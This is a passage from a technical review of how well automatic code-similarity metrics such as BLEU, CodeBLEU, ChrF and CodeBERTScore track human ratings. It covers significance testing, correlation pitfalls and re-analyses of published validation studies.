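and drop any system for which $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the six-model example the weak model has a $z$ of −11.9 and the others stay within ±1.2. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the weak model would be only 2.0 standard deviations out and would stay in. The rule looks only at human scores, since a system that the metric misjudges badly is evidence about the metric. The Gujarati–English case is a reason to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

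The opposite problem is a set of models or programs that are too much alike. If the relation between metric and ratings is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and the spread of one of the two quantities shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With $r=0.6$ and half the spread, $r'$ is $0.3/\sqrt{0.73}$, or about 0.35. The correlation falls because the candidates differ less while the metric's errors stay the same size. A study of five models that range from very poor to excellent can therefore report a very different correlation for the same metric than a study of five leading models.

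Low correlations among the best systems are weak evidence for the common worry that metrics fail on strong systems in particular. The organisers of the 2019 contest found that for 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation shrank as they removed weaker systems, and approached zero or went negative for the best four. Mathur and colleagues computed the correlation within a window of fixed size, moving it from the worst systems to the best. Across all language pairs, they found no consistent trend with quality. Groups of four similar systems gave erratic results whether the systems were good or bad. In German–English, for example, BLEU's correlation with the human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth.

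### Testing whether a difference is real

Researchers mostly use metrics to decide whether one model is better than another, and a higher score may be due to the choice of test problems. The usual check is paired bootstrap resampling, which Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested on BLEU with test sets as small as 300 sentences. For two models and 472 problems it works like this:

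1. Draw 472 problems at random from the test set, putting each one back, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
2. Compute both models' scores on this same draw.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and count how often the first model wins.

If one model wins in at least 950 of the 1,000 draws, the difference counts as significant at the 95% level. Both models are scored on the same draw because a draw with many easy problems raises both scores. The bootstrap also works for BLEU, which is not an average of per-program scores and so cannot be used with tests that need one number per program. However, the bootstrap covers only the variation that comes from which problems were selected. It does not account for a model that samples its answers producing different programs on a second run.

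Evtikhiev and Sokolov apply the same procedure to the human grades and compare the results with the metric's for every pair of models. They use the recombined sets of answers, a method taken from Roy and colleagues, because five real models make only ten pairs. A false positive is a significant difference in the metric's scores when the human grades show no significant difference or favour the other model. A false negative is a significant difference in the human grades but not in the metric's scores. Papers often call these type I and type II errors, but Mathur and colleagues use the labels the opposite way from Evtikhiev and Sokolov.

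Both errors were common among the 1,362 pairs of translation systems that Mathur and colleagues examined. When BLEU showed a significant difference of up to 3 points, raters found no significant difference in more than half the cases. When the difference was 3 to 5 points, raters found no significant difference in about a quarter. When BLEU showed no significant difference, raters still preferred one system half the time. Some of the false positives may have occurred because too few people rated the systems, not because the systems were equally good. The metric will therefore appear to make more of these errors in a study with few ratings than in a larger one.

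Comparing two metrics needs another test. It is tempting to report that a new metric correlates significantly with the ratings while BLEU does not, but this doesn't show that the two correlations differ. One may lie just above the threshold and the other just below. Both metrics also scored the same programs, so their correlations with the ratings are not independent. Graham and Baldwin recommend the Williams test, which takes this into account. With $r_{13}$ and $r_{23}$ for the correlations of the two metrics with the ratings, $r_{12}$ for their correlation with each other, and $n$ for the number of models,

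$$t=\frac{(r_{13}-r_{23})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}}{\sqrt{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{13}+r_{23})^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}},\qquad K=1-r_{12}^2-r_{13}^2-r_{23}^2+2r_{12}r_{13}r_{23}$$

and one compares $t$ with a t-distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. Take 12 models and two metrics that correlate with the ratings at 0.9 and 0.8. If the metrics correlate with each other at 0.90, $t$ is 1.53, short of the 1.83 needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If they correlate at 0.95, $t$ is 2.38 and the difference is significant. The more closely two metrics move together, the less room chance has to separate them.

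In the 2012 contest, Graham and Baldwin found that only 34% of the comparisons with BLEU showed a significant improvement, and no metric beat BLEU significantly in every language pair. For code, *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) reports a p-value below 0.05 for its finding that edit similarity follows the ratings of 11 experts more closely than BLEU does. The Williams test needs care when each data point is a single program, because it assumes that the points are independent, and five answers to the same problem are not. Resampling whole problems and recomputing both correlations each time avoids that assumption.

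Even a significant correlation leaves open what a metric is good for. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, answer in terms of saved labour. They keep the human ratings as the standard and use the metric only to make them go further. Two systems get human ratings on a small set of inputs and metric scores on a much larger one, and the estimated difference in quality is

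$$\hat\delta=\overline{\Delta Y}_{\text{rated}}+\lambda\left(\overline{\Delta F}_{\text{unrated}}-\overline{\Delta F}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

$\Delta Y$ is the difference between the two systems' ratings on an input, $\Delta F$ is the difference between their metric scores, and $\lambda$ is a weight computed from the data. The term in brackets corrects for a rated set that happened to favour one of the systems. When the unrated set is much larger than the rated one, the share of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between $\Delta Y$ and $\Delta F$. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the ratings, and 0.3 saves 9%. A metric that is reliably wrong, with a correlation of −0.6, also saves 36%, because $\lambda$ becomes negative.

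## Studies that compare rankings of models

The best-known validation studies of code metrics measure model-level agreement. The correlations are often above 0.9 but are based on very few models, so how each study handled the small sample matters a great deal.

### CodeBLEU and its eleven systems

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on three tasks: writing a Java method from its documentation, translating Java methods into C#, and repairing bugs in Java methods. They compared four systems on each of the first two tasks and three on bug fixing. One of the four "systems" for translation was a group of human programmers. The metric scores come from 500 test inputs per task. Ten judges who knew Java and C# rated the outputs for 50 inputs from 1 to 5. The averages were:

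| Task | System | BLEU | Exact match (%) | CodeBLEU | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Seq2Seq | 12.02 | 3.05 | 18.04 | 1.888 |
| | Seq2Action+MAML | 16.82 | 10.50 | 21.71 | 1.990 |
| | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 21.18 | 17.35 | 24.95 | 2.558 |
| | CodeGPT | 26.45 | 20.10 | 30.96 | 3.125 |
| Translation | Phrase-based | 44.53 | 13.20 | 45.71 | 3.250 |
| | Transformer | 54.84 | 31.75 | 61.14 | 3.771 |
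| | Transformer+CodeBERT | 80.18 | 60.20 | 82.74 | 4.036 |
| | Human programmers | 81.14 | 63.50 | 84.75 | 4.252 |
| Bug fixing | LSTM | 90.35 | 3.00 | 80.81 | 1.378 |
| | Transformer | 91.40 | 7.01 | 82.16 | 1.545 |
| | Transformer+CodeBERT | 92.80 | 17.60 | 83.85 | 2.022 |

In all three tasks, every metric puts the systems in the same order as the judges. A rank correlation would therefore be 1 throughout, and the Pearson correlations that Ren and colleagues report differ only because the metrics space the systems differently. The last row below is an addition. It replaces the metric with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, given to the systems in order of their ratings:

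| Pearson correlation with ratings | Text to code | Translation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.966 | 0.977 | 0.963 |

The plain numbers do about as well as BLEU on the first task and better than CodeBLEU on the second. Any score that rises steadily from the weakest system to the strongest will correlate with the ratings at about this level. Ordering the systems correctly is also not very hard, since a random order is correct one time in 24 for four systems and one time in six for three.

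A correlation computed from only four systems has a wide confidence interval. The usual method converts the correlation to $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ systems, or 1 for four systems. CodeBLEU's correlation of 0.977 becomes $z=2.23$, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 4.19, which converts back to correlations from 0.26 to 0.9995. For exact match on the same task, the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.998. With three systems, as in bug fixing, the formula divides by zero and gives no interval. More judges or more inputs would have made each average more precise but would not have added data points to the correlation.

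CodeBLEU's lead over BLEU is even less certain than the correlations. On text to code, the Williams test gives a $t$ of about 0.4, well below the 6.3 needed for significance at the 5% level. The largest reported lead, 5.6 points on bug fixing, seems to come from a misprint. The paper prints a correlation of 0.923 for BLEU on that task, but the averages in the table give 0.982, slightly above CodeBLEU's 0.979. The other eight printed correlations agree with the averages to within 0.002.

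Ren and colleagues tested whether the differences between systems' CodeBLEU scores were significant. They divided the 500 inputs into 20 blocks and compared neighbouring systems' scores across the blocks. All the differences were significant, with $t$ values from 2.1 to 38, so a new sample of inputs would probably give the systems the same CodeBLEU order. The test does not show whether programmers would agree with that order.

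The recommended weights, which favour the tree and data-flow parts, are supported by the same weak evidence. They raised the three correlations from 0.977 to 0.981, from 0.970 to 0.975 and from 0.979 to 0.980, but Ren and colleagues measured these gains on the same eleven averages they used to choose the weights. The tree match alone reached 0.985 and 0.977 on the first two tasks, higher than the recommended mixture. With so few systems, none of these differences means much, so the study gives no real reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

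### Why exact match won on bug fixing

Exact match, the crudest of the three metrics, has the highest correlation in the study, 0.999 on bug fixing. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the judges looking for the one natural repair that these small bugs usually have. A repaired method is nearly identical to the broken one, so BLEU is above 90 for all three systems and would also be high for a system that returned its input unchanged.

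The averages fit this explanation closely. If the judges gave 5 to every exact match and an average of 1.3 to everything else, the three systems would have ratings of 1.41, 1.56 and 1.95. Their actual ratings are 1.38, 1.55 and 2.02. In the text-to-code task, however, the judges evidently gave credit for methods that differed from the reference. CodeGPT matched the reference in only 20% of cases but had an average rating of 3.1, so even if all its matches earned a 5, its other answers must have averaged about 2.7.

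The bug-fixing scores also show that the same BLEU score can mean different things in different tasks. CodeGPT had a BLEU score of 26 on text to code and a rating of 3.1, while the best bug-fixing system had a BLEU score of 93 and a rating of 2.0. Across all eleven systems together, the correlation with the ratings is 0.03 for BLEU, 0.16 for CodeBLEU and 0.87 for exact match. Exact match is the share of programs identical to the reference, which is at least the same kind of quantity in every task, whereas BLEU depends heavily on how much of the answer the input already contains.

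### Five real models on one-line Python problems

*Out of the BLEU*, published by Evtikhiev, Bogomolov, Sokolov and Bryksin in 2022 with a journal version in 2023, compares six metrics on two Python datasets. CoNaLa consists of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow with answers that are nearly always one line long. Its test set has 500 reference answers to 472 different questions. The Hearthstone dataset consists of classes that implement cards from the game Hearthstone, with 66 cards for testing.

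The CoNaLa comparison covered five models: the baseline published with the dataset, three versions of tranX, and Codex. TranX is a neural network that builds a program's syntax tree step by step. Its plain version was trained on CoNaLa's training set, a stronger version was also trained on a much larger collection of uncurated Stack Overflow answers, and the strongest added a step that reranks the model's top outputs. Codex, OpenAI's code model from 2021, was not trained on CoNaLa, but its prompt included three worked examples.

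The raters were colleagues and people who answered posts on Twitter, all doing research in software engineering. They graded 2,860 snippets for helpfulness, including the references, and could stop whenever they liked. (The introduction of the paper mentions 12 raters and the description of the survey 16.) Evtikhiev and colleagues combined the grades for each snippet into one and multiplied by 25 to get a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the Pearson correlation across the five models, computed from their averages:

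| | Baseline | TranX | TranX, more training | TranX, reranked | Codex | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 8.7 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.1 | 59.9 | |
| ChrF | 17.5 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 42.8 | 0.995 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.5 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 56.5 | 0.94 |
| METEOR | 28.4 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 0.90 |
| CodeBLEU | 31.0 | 33.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 46.6 | 0.89 |
| RUBY | 43.3 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 57.7 | 0.86 |
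| BLEU | 12.4 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 0.85 |

BLEU correlates fairly well with the raters' scores here (0.85), but it doesn't reflect the largest improvement among the better models. Codex and the reranked tranX have nearly equal BLEU scores, 33.0 and 33.1, while the raters gave them 59.9 and 40.1. The high correlation comes mostly from the baseline, which was so poor that its BLEU score and its rating were both far below those of the other models.

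A likely reason for the tie is that TranX was trained on thousands of CoNaLa answers and could learn how they were usually worded. Codex was shown only three, so more of its useful answers were probably worded differently from the references.

CodeBLEU and RUBY scores separate Codex from the other models but barely distinguish the others. The baseline scores 43.3 on RUBY and plain tranX scores 43.5, although the raters' scores were 8.7 and 26.7. No two of the three tranX versions differ significantly on CodeBLEU. ChrF, ROUGE-L and METEOR match the raters' scores on all ten pairs of models, both on which model is better and on whether the difference is significant.

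The confidence interval for BLEU's correlation of 0.85 is again very wide, from −0.14 to 0.99. ChrF's advantage over BLEU is better supported. The Williams test gives a $t$ of about 4.1, which is above the 2.9 required for significance in a one-sided test with five models but below the 4.3 required in a two-sided test. The calculation also doesn't correct for choosing ChrF as the best of six metrics after seeing the results.

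### Recombining the models

Ten pairs of models are too few to work out how large a difference in scores must be before one can trust it. Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021), in *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, had met the same problem with programs that describe Java methods in English. They collected ratings from 226 people and created additional "synthetic" models by mixing the real models' outputs. Differences of less than 2 points on any metric turned out to be unreliable. Between 2 and 5 points, METEOR and ChrF became highly reliable, but BLEU did not. (*Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) later used the same ratings to test further metrics, including some that compare a description with the code instead of with a reference description.)

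Evtikhiev and colleagues applied the method to code as follows:

1. Take one model's answers and replace the worst-rated 1% with the best-rated answers that any model gave to the same problems.
2. Do the same for 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the answers, which gives eight improved versions of the model.
3. Make eight worsened versions in the opposite way, replacing the best-rated answers with the worst-rated ones.
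4. For every pair of models, real or synthetic, use the bootstrap to test whether the metric scores differ significantly, and then whether the ratings do.
5. Sort the pairs into bins by the size of the metric difference, with a separate bin for pairs that the metric cannot tell apart, and count how often metric and raters disagree in each bin.

After removing duplicates they had 3,321 pairs for CoNaLa and 435 for Hearthstone. The table gives the share of pairs with a disagreement, whether a false positive or a false negative, first among all pairs and then only among those where the metric found a significant difference:

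| | CoNaLa, all pairs | CoNaLa, metric finds a difference | Hearthstone, all pairs | Hearthstone, metric finds a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF | 8.5% | 4.5% | 28.3% | 9.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.7% | 4.8% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| METEOR | 14.2% | 6.6% | 42.1% | 17.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5% | 5.5% | 62.5% | 6.3% |
| BLEU | 18.0% | 8.0% | 45.1% | 22.3% |
| RUBY | 19.2% | 8.2% | 33.6% | 3.7% |

Most of the disagreements are false negatives. On CoNaLa, when the difference in a metric's scores was not significant, the raters still found a significant difference in 65% (ChrF) to 86% (RUBY) of cases. Significant differences in metric scores were much more reliable, and the raters agreed with at least 91% of them for every metric. False negatives also explain CodeBLEU's 62.5% disagreement rate on Hearthstone. Its scores did not differ significantly for 356 of the 435 pairs, but the raters found a significant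 difference in three quarters of those 356.

A metric's reliability also depends on the size of the difference in scores. Evtikhiev and colleagues call a metric reliable if it disagrees with the raters in less than 5% of pairs. On CoNaLa, no metric was reliable for differences of 2 to 5 points, and disagreement ranged from 9.4% for CodeBLEU to 21.0% for RUBY. They therefore recommend requiring a difference of at least 5 points on CoNaLa. For Hearthstone, they recommend at least 2 points.

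These thresholds are minimums, and some metrics are unreliable even above them. When scores on CoNaLa differed by 5 to 10 points, BLEU disagreed with the raters in 12.0% of pairs, METEOR in 9.3% and CodeBLEU in 5.8%. On Hearthstone, BLEU's disagreement rate rose from 24.4% for differences of 2 to 4 points to 27.3% for larger ones. A five-point lead in BLEU is therefore weaker evidence than the same lead in ChrF, for which the disagreement rate on CoNaLa was 2.8%.

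When two CoNaLa models differed significantly on BLEU but by less than 2 points, BLEU disagreed with the raters only 2.7% of the time, much less than for larger differences. Most of these pairs are probably versions of the same model, and even a fraction of a point can be a significant difference between models that share nearly all their answers. The rate of disagreement is no longer low if one includes the pairs that the metric could not separate. ROUGE-L, for example, then disagrees with the raters in about 42% of all pairs less than 2 points apart.

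Using several text metrics together gives limited protection against error, at least in translation, because the metrics often make the same mistakes. Mathur and colleagues compared the errors of five metrics on pairs of real translation systems and found that all five shared more than half of the errors that any one of them made. BLEU and TER, an edit-distance metric, shared 80%. A model that leads on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR may therefore lead on all three because of the same feature of its wording.

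### How far to trust the error rates

The synthetic models are a clever way to get more comparisons from a small set of ratings, but they make the metrics look worse than they are in one respect. Evtikhiev and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which answers to swap and to judge whether the resulting model was better, so every swap in an improved version raises the rating.

The bootstrap is extremely sensitive to one-sided changes of this kind. Suppose that an improved version differs from the original in $k$ answers out of 472, all with higher ratings. It wins on every resampled test set that includes at least one of these answers and ties on the others. The chance that a resampled set contains none of them is

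$$\left(1-\frac{k}{472}\right)^{472}\approx e^{-k}$$

For $k=3$ this is 4.9%, so the new version wins more than 95% of the time. Three better answers out of 472 are therefore enough for a significant difference in the ratings, and even the smallest change in the study, 1%, replaces four or five. Metric scores rise for some of the replaced answers and fall for others, so the difference in scores becomes significant only after many more replacements. This asymmetry causes much of the very high rate of false negatives, and the ratings of two independently trained models would rarely differ in only one direction.

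Luck in the grading adds to the effect. Each CoNaLa snippet had about 4.5 grades, so the top-rated answer to a problem may have scored highest partly because its graders were generous. Choosing the best-rated answers therefore makes the ratings improve by more than they would if new people graded the same answers. The study counts it as an error when a metric fails to detect this extra improvement.

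The 5% standard is also demanding, and nobody tested whether a second group of human raters would meet it. A second group would not reproduce all of the first group's significance results. When the true difference between two models lies right at the threshold, a second group would find it significant only about half the time. Without that test, it is hard to say how much of an 8.5% disagreement is due to the metric.

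The number of pairs is also misleading. Each real model has 16 synthetic versions, so two real models can produce up to 17 × 17 = 289 pairs. If BLEU underrates Codex relative to the reranked tranX, that one mistake can recur in most of their 289 pairs. BLEU's 18.0% error rate on CoNaLa amounts to 596 errors, but the independent information comes from the ten pairs of real models. On those, BLEU made two errors, CodeBLEU and RUBY made three each, and the other three metrics made none.

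Hearthstone has only two real models, NL2Code and GCNN, and so only one real pair. Before duplicates were removed, nearly half of the Hearthstone pairs compared two versions of the same model. On the real pair, four raters who graded every snippet gave NL2Code 68.2 and GCNN 65.5, which is not a significant difference. The difference in scores was also not significant for CodeBLEU, ChrF and RUBY, but it was for BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which gave a false positive in favour of NL2Code. This is almost the reverse of the result for all 435 pairs, in which ROUGE-L had the lowest rate of disagreement and CodeBLEU the highest. Neither result is a sound basis for choosing a metric.

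The Hearthstone dataset is also unusual because nearly every card class has the same outline, a constructor and one other method, so any competent answer shares most of its text with the reference. Both models score between 69 and 87 on all six metrics. Evtikhiev and colleagues chose Hearthstone partly because its longer programs, unlike one-line answers, would give CodeBLEU and RUBY some structure to compare. Neither metric did clearly better than the metrics from machine translation.

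They had meant to include Codex but left it out because it reproduced the reference solutions. When they did not tightly limit the length of its output, it generated several classes from the test set in a single run, which suggests that it had seen whole files of the dataset during training. Including it would probably have made the metrics look better. A model that reproduces the references gets top scores from every similarity metric and presumably from the raters too, and one such outlier among three models would have pushed all the correlations towards 1.

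### Newer models

The models in these studies are now outdated. NL2Code dates from 2017, tranX and the CoNaLa baseline from 2018, GCNN from 2019 and Codex from 2021. The systems that Ren and colleagues tested are from 2020 or earlier. Codex, the best of the CoNaLa models, averaged about 2.4 out of 4 for helpfulness on one-line problems.

Experience in machine translation suggests that such results do not automatically hold for other sets of systems. Mathur and colleagues cite a review by Ehud Reiter which found that BLEU's correlation with human scores for English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016, although BLEU stayed mostly the same. The correlation was low for most of the years up to 2012, possibly because the contests included good rule-based systems whose wording differed from the references. Once nearly all the systems were neural networks, the correlations were high.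 The same metric can agree well or poorly with human scores depending on how alike the competing systems are. A code metric validated on versions of tranX may fail when one of the competitors has learned to program from a different source, as BLEU failed with Codex.

Similarity scores are still used. *DevBench* (2026), a code generation benchmark, reports pass@1 and scores from a model judge, along with a token-based cosine similarity and the share of completions whose first line matches the reference.

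Bauerfeind and colleagues repeated the comparison of rankings with models from 2024 and 2025. The task was to write scenes for a driving simulator in Scenic, a language related to Python, from descriptions in English. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For each of 30 descriptions, 11 researchers from the automotive field saw a reference simulation with its code, and a video and the code of each model's simulation if it had produced one. Five of the 11 had used Scenic before. The correlations between average scores and average ratings were:

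| | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ChrF | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Share of programs that compile | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Share that yield a simulation | 0.54 | 0.30 |

BLEU's 0.81 is close to the 0.85 for the CoNaLa models, which mildly supports using it for rough rankings. ChrF no longer has the clear lead it had on CoNaLa and is level with BLEU. But with five models, the interval for even the highest value, 0.85, runs from −0.15 to 0.99. The same text metrics had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.34 for single programs.

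The experts' averages also combine how often a model produced a working simulation with how good its simulations were. Gemini's overall score was low because it produced only 11 out of 30, although those 11 were of high quality. Producing a simulation did not guarantee a good rating. The small Qwen model produced 21, but many of them left out parts of the description or added things that were not in it. This is why the share of programs that yield a simulation has the lowest correlation in the table.

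Bauerfeind and colleagues combined edit similarity with the compilation rate because this combination had the highest rank correlation, 0.90, on the five models that experts had rated. They then used the combined score to rank all 13 models in their study. The small Qwen model, at 70.9, ranked above Claude Sonnet 4, at 66.5, although the experts had rated Claude higher. GPT-5, which the experts had not rated, came tenth, just behind a 13-billion-parameter version of the open model CodeLlama. Bauerfeind and colleagues do not expect human evaluation to confirm this ranking, and recommend such scores only for narrowing down the candidates before people rate them.

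## Studies that compare scores and ratings program by program

On single programs, text metrics mostly have correlations of 0.2 to 0.7 with programmers' ratings, well below the correlations for whole models. The program-level correlations are more precise because they are based on hundreds or thousands of programs instead of four or five models. But they are still sometimes hard to interpret, because they can change a lot depending on which programs researchers exclude and whether they pool programs written for different tasks.

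### Java methods translated into C#

Tran and colleagues started from 34,209 pairs of methods in nine open-source projects that developers had ported from Java to C#. They ran translation systems on the Java versions and drew 375 methods at random for each system. The 2,250 scores from their one developer amount to six such sets, one of them from a deliberately scrambled version of mppSMT. They report Spearman correlations with the developer's scores for mppSMT, lpSMT and GNMT, Google's neural translation model:

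| | mppSMT | lpSMT | GNMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.523 | 0.570 | 0.658 |
| Token edit distance | 0.549 | 0.533 | 0.692 |
| RUBY | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.764 |
| Syntax trees only | 0.820 | 0.786 | 0.734 |
| Dependence graphs only | 0.910 | 0.823 | 0.927 |
| *Methods with a tree, of 375* | 292 | 123 | 155 |
| *Methods with a graph, of 375* | 239 | 75 | 128 |

BLEU and RUBY both cover all 375 methods, so the comparison between them is fair, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Even for GNMT, where the gap is smallest, the rough 95% intervals do not overlap (0.60 to 0.71 for BLEU and 0.72 to 0.80 for RUBY).

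A program dependence graph can be built only for code that is close to well formed, so the graph-based correlation of 0.910 for mppSMT covers 239 methods and leaves out 136. BLEU's 0.523 includes those 136, some of which are the kind it handles worst, such as a translation with nearly all the right tokens but one bracket in the wrong place. Tran and colleagues do not give BLEU's correlation on the 239 methods alone, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the graphs and how much from the easier sample. They also write that RUBY cannot in general do better than its tree or graph part. For GNMT, however, RUBY's correlation is 0.764 and the tree part's is 0.734, which is possible only because the two figures cover different methods.

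Some of the graphs' advantage over BLEU is probably real. The developer's scores for mppSMT averaged 0.914 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 3.7 out of 4, so about two thirds or more of the methods got the top mark. Many of these differed from the reference in harmless ways, such as a variable renamed throughout, an added `this`, or a getter in place of a direct field access. Methods that differ only in these ways can have the same dependence graph, but their BLEU scores ranged from about 0.5 to 1. That spread lowers BLEU's rank correlation with the developer's scores, because the developer rated these methods equally.

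RUBY may also benefit from its fallback, because its tree comparison is more lenient than its token comparison. An error in a fifth of the nodes lowers the score by 0.1, compared with 0.2 for an error in a fifth of the tokens. This small bonus for code that parses could explain part of RUBY's lead over BLEU.

To see where RUBY works, Tran and colleagues used the RANSAC algorithm to find a large group of translations on which RUBY's scores agreed with the developer's. It found 308, with a correlation of 0.955. The high correlation means little because the translations were selected for agreement. RUBY detected the same functionality despite different tokens in only 32 of the 308. In another 66, the translation had the right calls and variables but used them incorrectly, and RUBY gave partial credit for the shared sub-trees.

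All of these results depend on one developer's scores, and some of them are puzzling. lpSMT's methods averaged 3.5 out of 4, although the tool could not build a syntax tree for two thirds of them. Even if all 123 methods with a tree got full marks, the other 252 must have averaged 3.3. So the developer must have marked dozens of methods without a tree as usable unchanged. Either the developer overlooked syntax errors or the tool failed on valid code.

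The C# study would have benefited from a second rater. In *Vision2Code* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code that reproduces an image, four people rated the same 180 outputs. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.75, and the average of all four had 0.92. No metric could be expected to exceed a correlation of about 0.87 with a single rater whose reliability was 0.75. The graph metric's correlations of 0.91 and 0.93 are higher, so the C# developer must have been more consistent. That is plausible, because the developer could see the reference, and comparing a method with the reference is close to what the metric does.

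### The CoNaLa ratings, used again

The helpfulness ratings that Evtikhiev and colleagues collected for one-line Python answers have become a standard test for new metrics. Zhou and colleagues used them to compare CodeBERTScore with eight older metrics. The table below shows six of the eight. The third column converts Kendall's $\tau$ into the share of untied pairs that the metric puts in the raters' order, which is $(1+\tau)/2$. The last column repeats the correlations across the five models, where they exist:

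| | Kendall's $\tau$, same question | Pairs in the raters' order | Pearson, single snippets | Pearson, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.517 | 76% | 0.674 | |
| ChrF | 0.470 | 74% | 0.635 | 0.995 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.420 | 71% | 0.619 | 0.94 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.411 | 71% | 0.598 | |
| BLEU | 0.374 | 69% | 0.604 | 0.85 |
| METEOR | 0.366 | 68% | 0.581 | 0.90 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.350 | 68% | 0.539 | 0.89 |

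CodeBERTScore, the best metric, picks the better of two answers to the same question 76% of the time, so a programmer who relied on it would choose the worse one about a quarter of the time. BLEU is right 69% of the time, and random choice would be right 50% of the time.

Even this may be optimistic for the most common use, choosing among several answers from one model. Each question in the dataset has one answer from each of five models, so every pair compares two different models. Raters found the baseline far less helpful than Codex, so a rule that ignored the code and always preferred Codex would order most of the pairs containing those two models correctly. A metric that merely detects the baseline's typical faults would do the same, but it wouldn't help choose among ten answers from Codex.

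CodeBLEU comes last, below the plain BLEU score that it was meant to improve on, probably because one-line answers have almost no structure to compare. Suppose the reference is `os.listdir(folder)`, which lists the contents of a folder, and the candidate is `os.rmdir(folder)`, which deletes it. Once the leaves are removed, both syntax trees show a call to something inside a module with one argument. The tree match is therefore 1, as it would be for any other call of this form. Neither line passes a value from one variable to another, so the reference has no data flows, and the share of them found in the candidate is 0 divided by 0. Software has to replace this with a fixed number, which can't help to rank the candidates. There are also no keywords to weight. The line's effect depends entirely on the name `listdir`, which the structural parts discard.

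C# methods have declarations, branches and loops, and the translation systems often put correct pieces in the wrong places, which comparing trees or graphs can reveal. The results for RUBY and CodeBLEU are compatible because comparing structure helps when programs are long enough to contain structural errors.

### Tuning on the test data

CodeBERTScore's lead over ChrF, 0.517 to 0.470, needs a correction because Zhou and colleagues tuned their own metric but not the others. The token vectors can come from any of CodeBERT's twelve layers, and the score can be either $F_1$ or $F_3$, which gives 24 versions of the metric. For CoNaLa, they used layer 7 with $F_1$. BLEU and ChrF also have settings, such as n-gram length and the weight of recall, but nobody chose those to fit these ratings.

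The best of 24 versions will look better than it is, even if all of them are equally good. Zhou and colleagues divided the data into three parts and averaged the results. The standard deviation for CodeBERTScore was 0.024, so the average has a standard error of about 0.014. If the 24 versions were independent, the best result would on average exceed its true value by about two standard errors, or 0.03. The real versions are very similar, which makes the overestimate smaller, and choosing the version on two parts and testing it on the third would remove most of it. The paper names only one layer for the whole dataset, so it is unclear how strictly they separated choosing from testing. CodeBERTScore would probably still lead on new data, but by less than the reported 0.047.

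The choice of layer is also a practical problem, because someone with a new task and no ratings has no way to find the best one. For four other datasets, where the target was test results instead of ratings, Zhou and colleagues chose layers 7, 9, 10 and 11. They used layer 9 for the Python dataset in that group but layer 7 for CoNaLa, which is also Python, so knowing the programming language is not enough to choose the layer.

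Putting the task description in front of the code before computing the vectors raises $\tau$ from 0.50 to 0.52. Most of the lead over ChrF therefore comes from soft token matching, not from the description.

### Different results from the same ratings

*MATCH* (2025), which proposes a trained metric, reports new correlations for the older metrics on the same CoNaLa ratings. It reports a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.256 for CodeBLEU, compared with 0.350 in the CodeBERTScore paper, and 0.577 for CodeBERTScore, compared with 0.517. The gap between the two metrics nearly doubles, from 0.17 to 0.32, although the programs and raters are the same. The difference must therefore come from how the researchers combined the grades, split the data, treated ties or tokenised the code.

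One possible cause is that the analysis includes the human-written references. Both papers describe 2,860 snippets from five models on 472 questions, but one snippet per model per question would make only 2,360. The other 500 are evidently the references, which the raters graded without knowing what they were. A reference compared with itself gets a perfect score on every similarity metric, and raters presumably graded most of them highly, so including them would raise the correlations of all the metrics.

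Because so many comparisons use this one dataset, they are less independent than they seem. Any bias in its raters or peculiarity in its five models affects every paper that uses it in the same way. Researchers also gradually fit their metrics to these ratings when they test several versions of a metric on them and publish the best one.

### Understanding, agreeing and using

Helpfulness combines several judgements that raters can also make separately. In 2022, 43 students, researchers and professional developers rated 614 Python answers to short questions from two test sets, CoNaLa's and a newer one built from Stack Overflow. They rated, from −2 to 2, whether they understood the code, whether they agreed that it answered the question, and whether they would use it. Agreement and willingness to use the code were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.90, but understanding explained only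 44% of the variation in agreement. Raters tended to understand one model's answers to Stack Overflow questions (average 0.92) but disagree that they answered the question (average −0.32).

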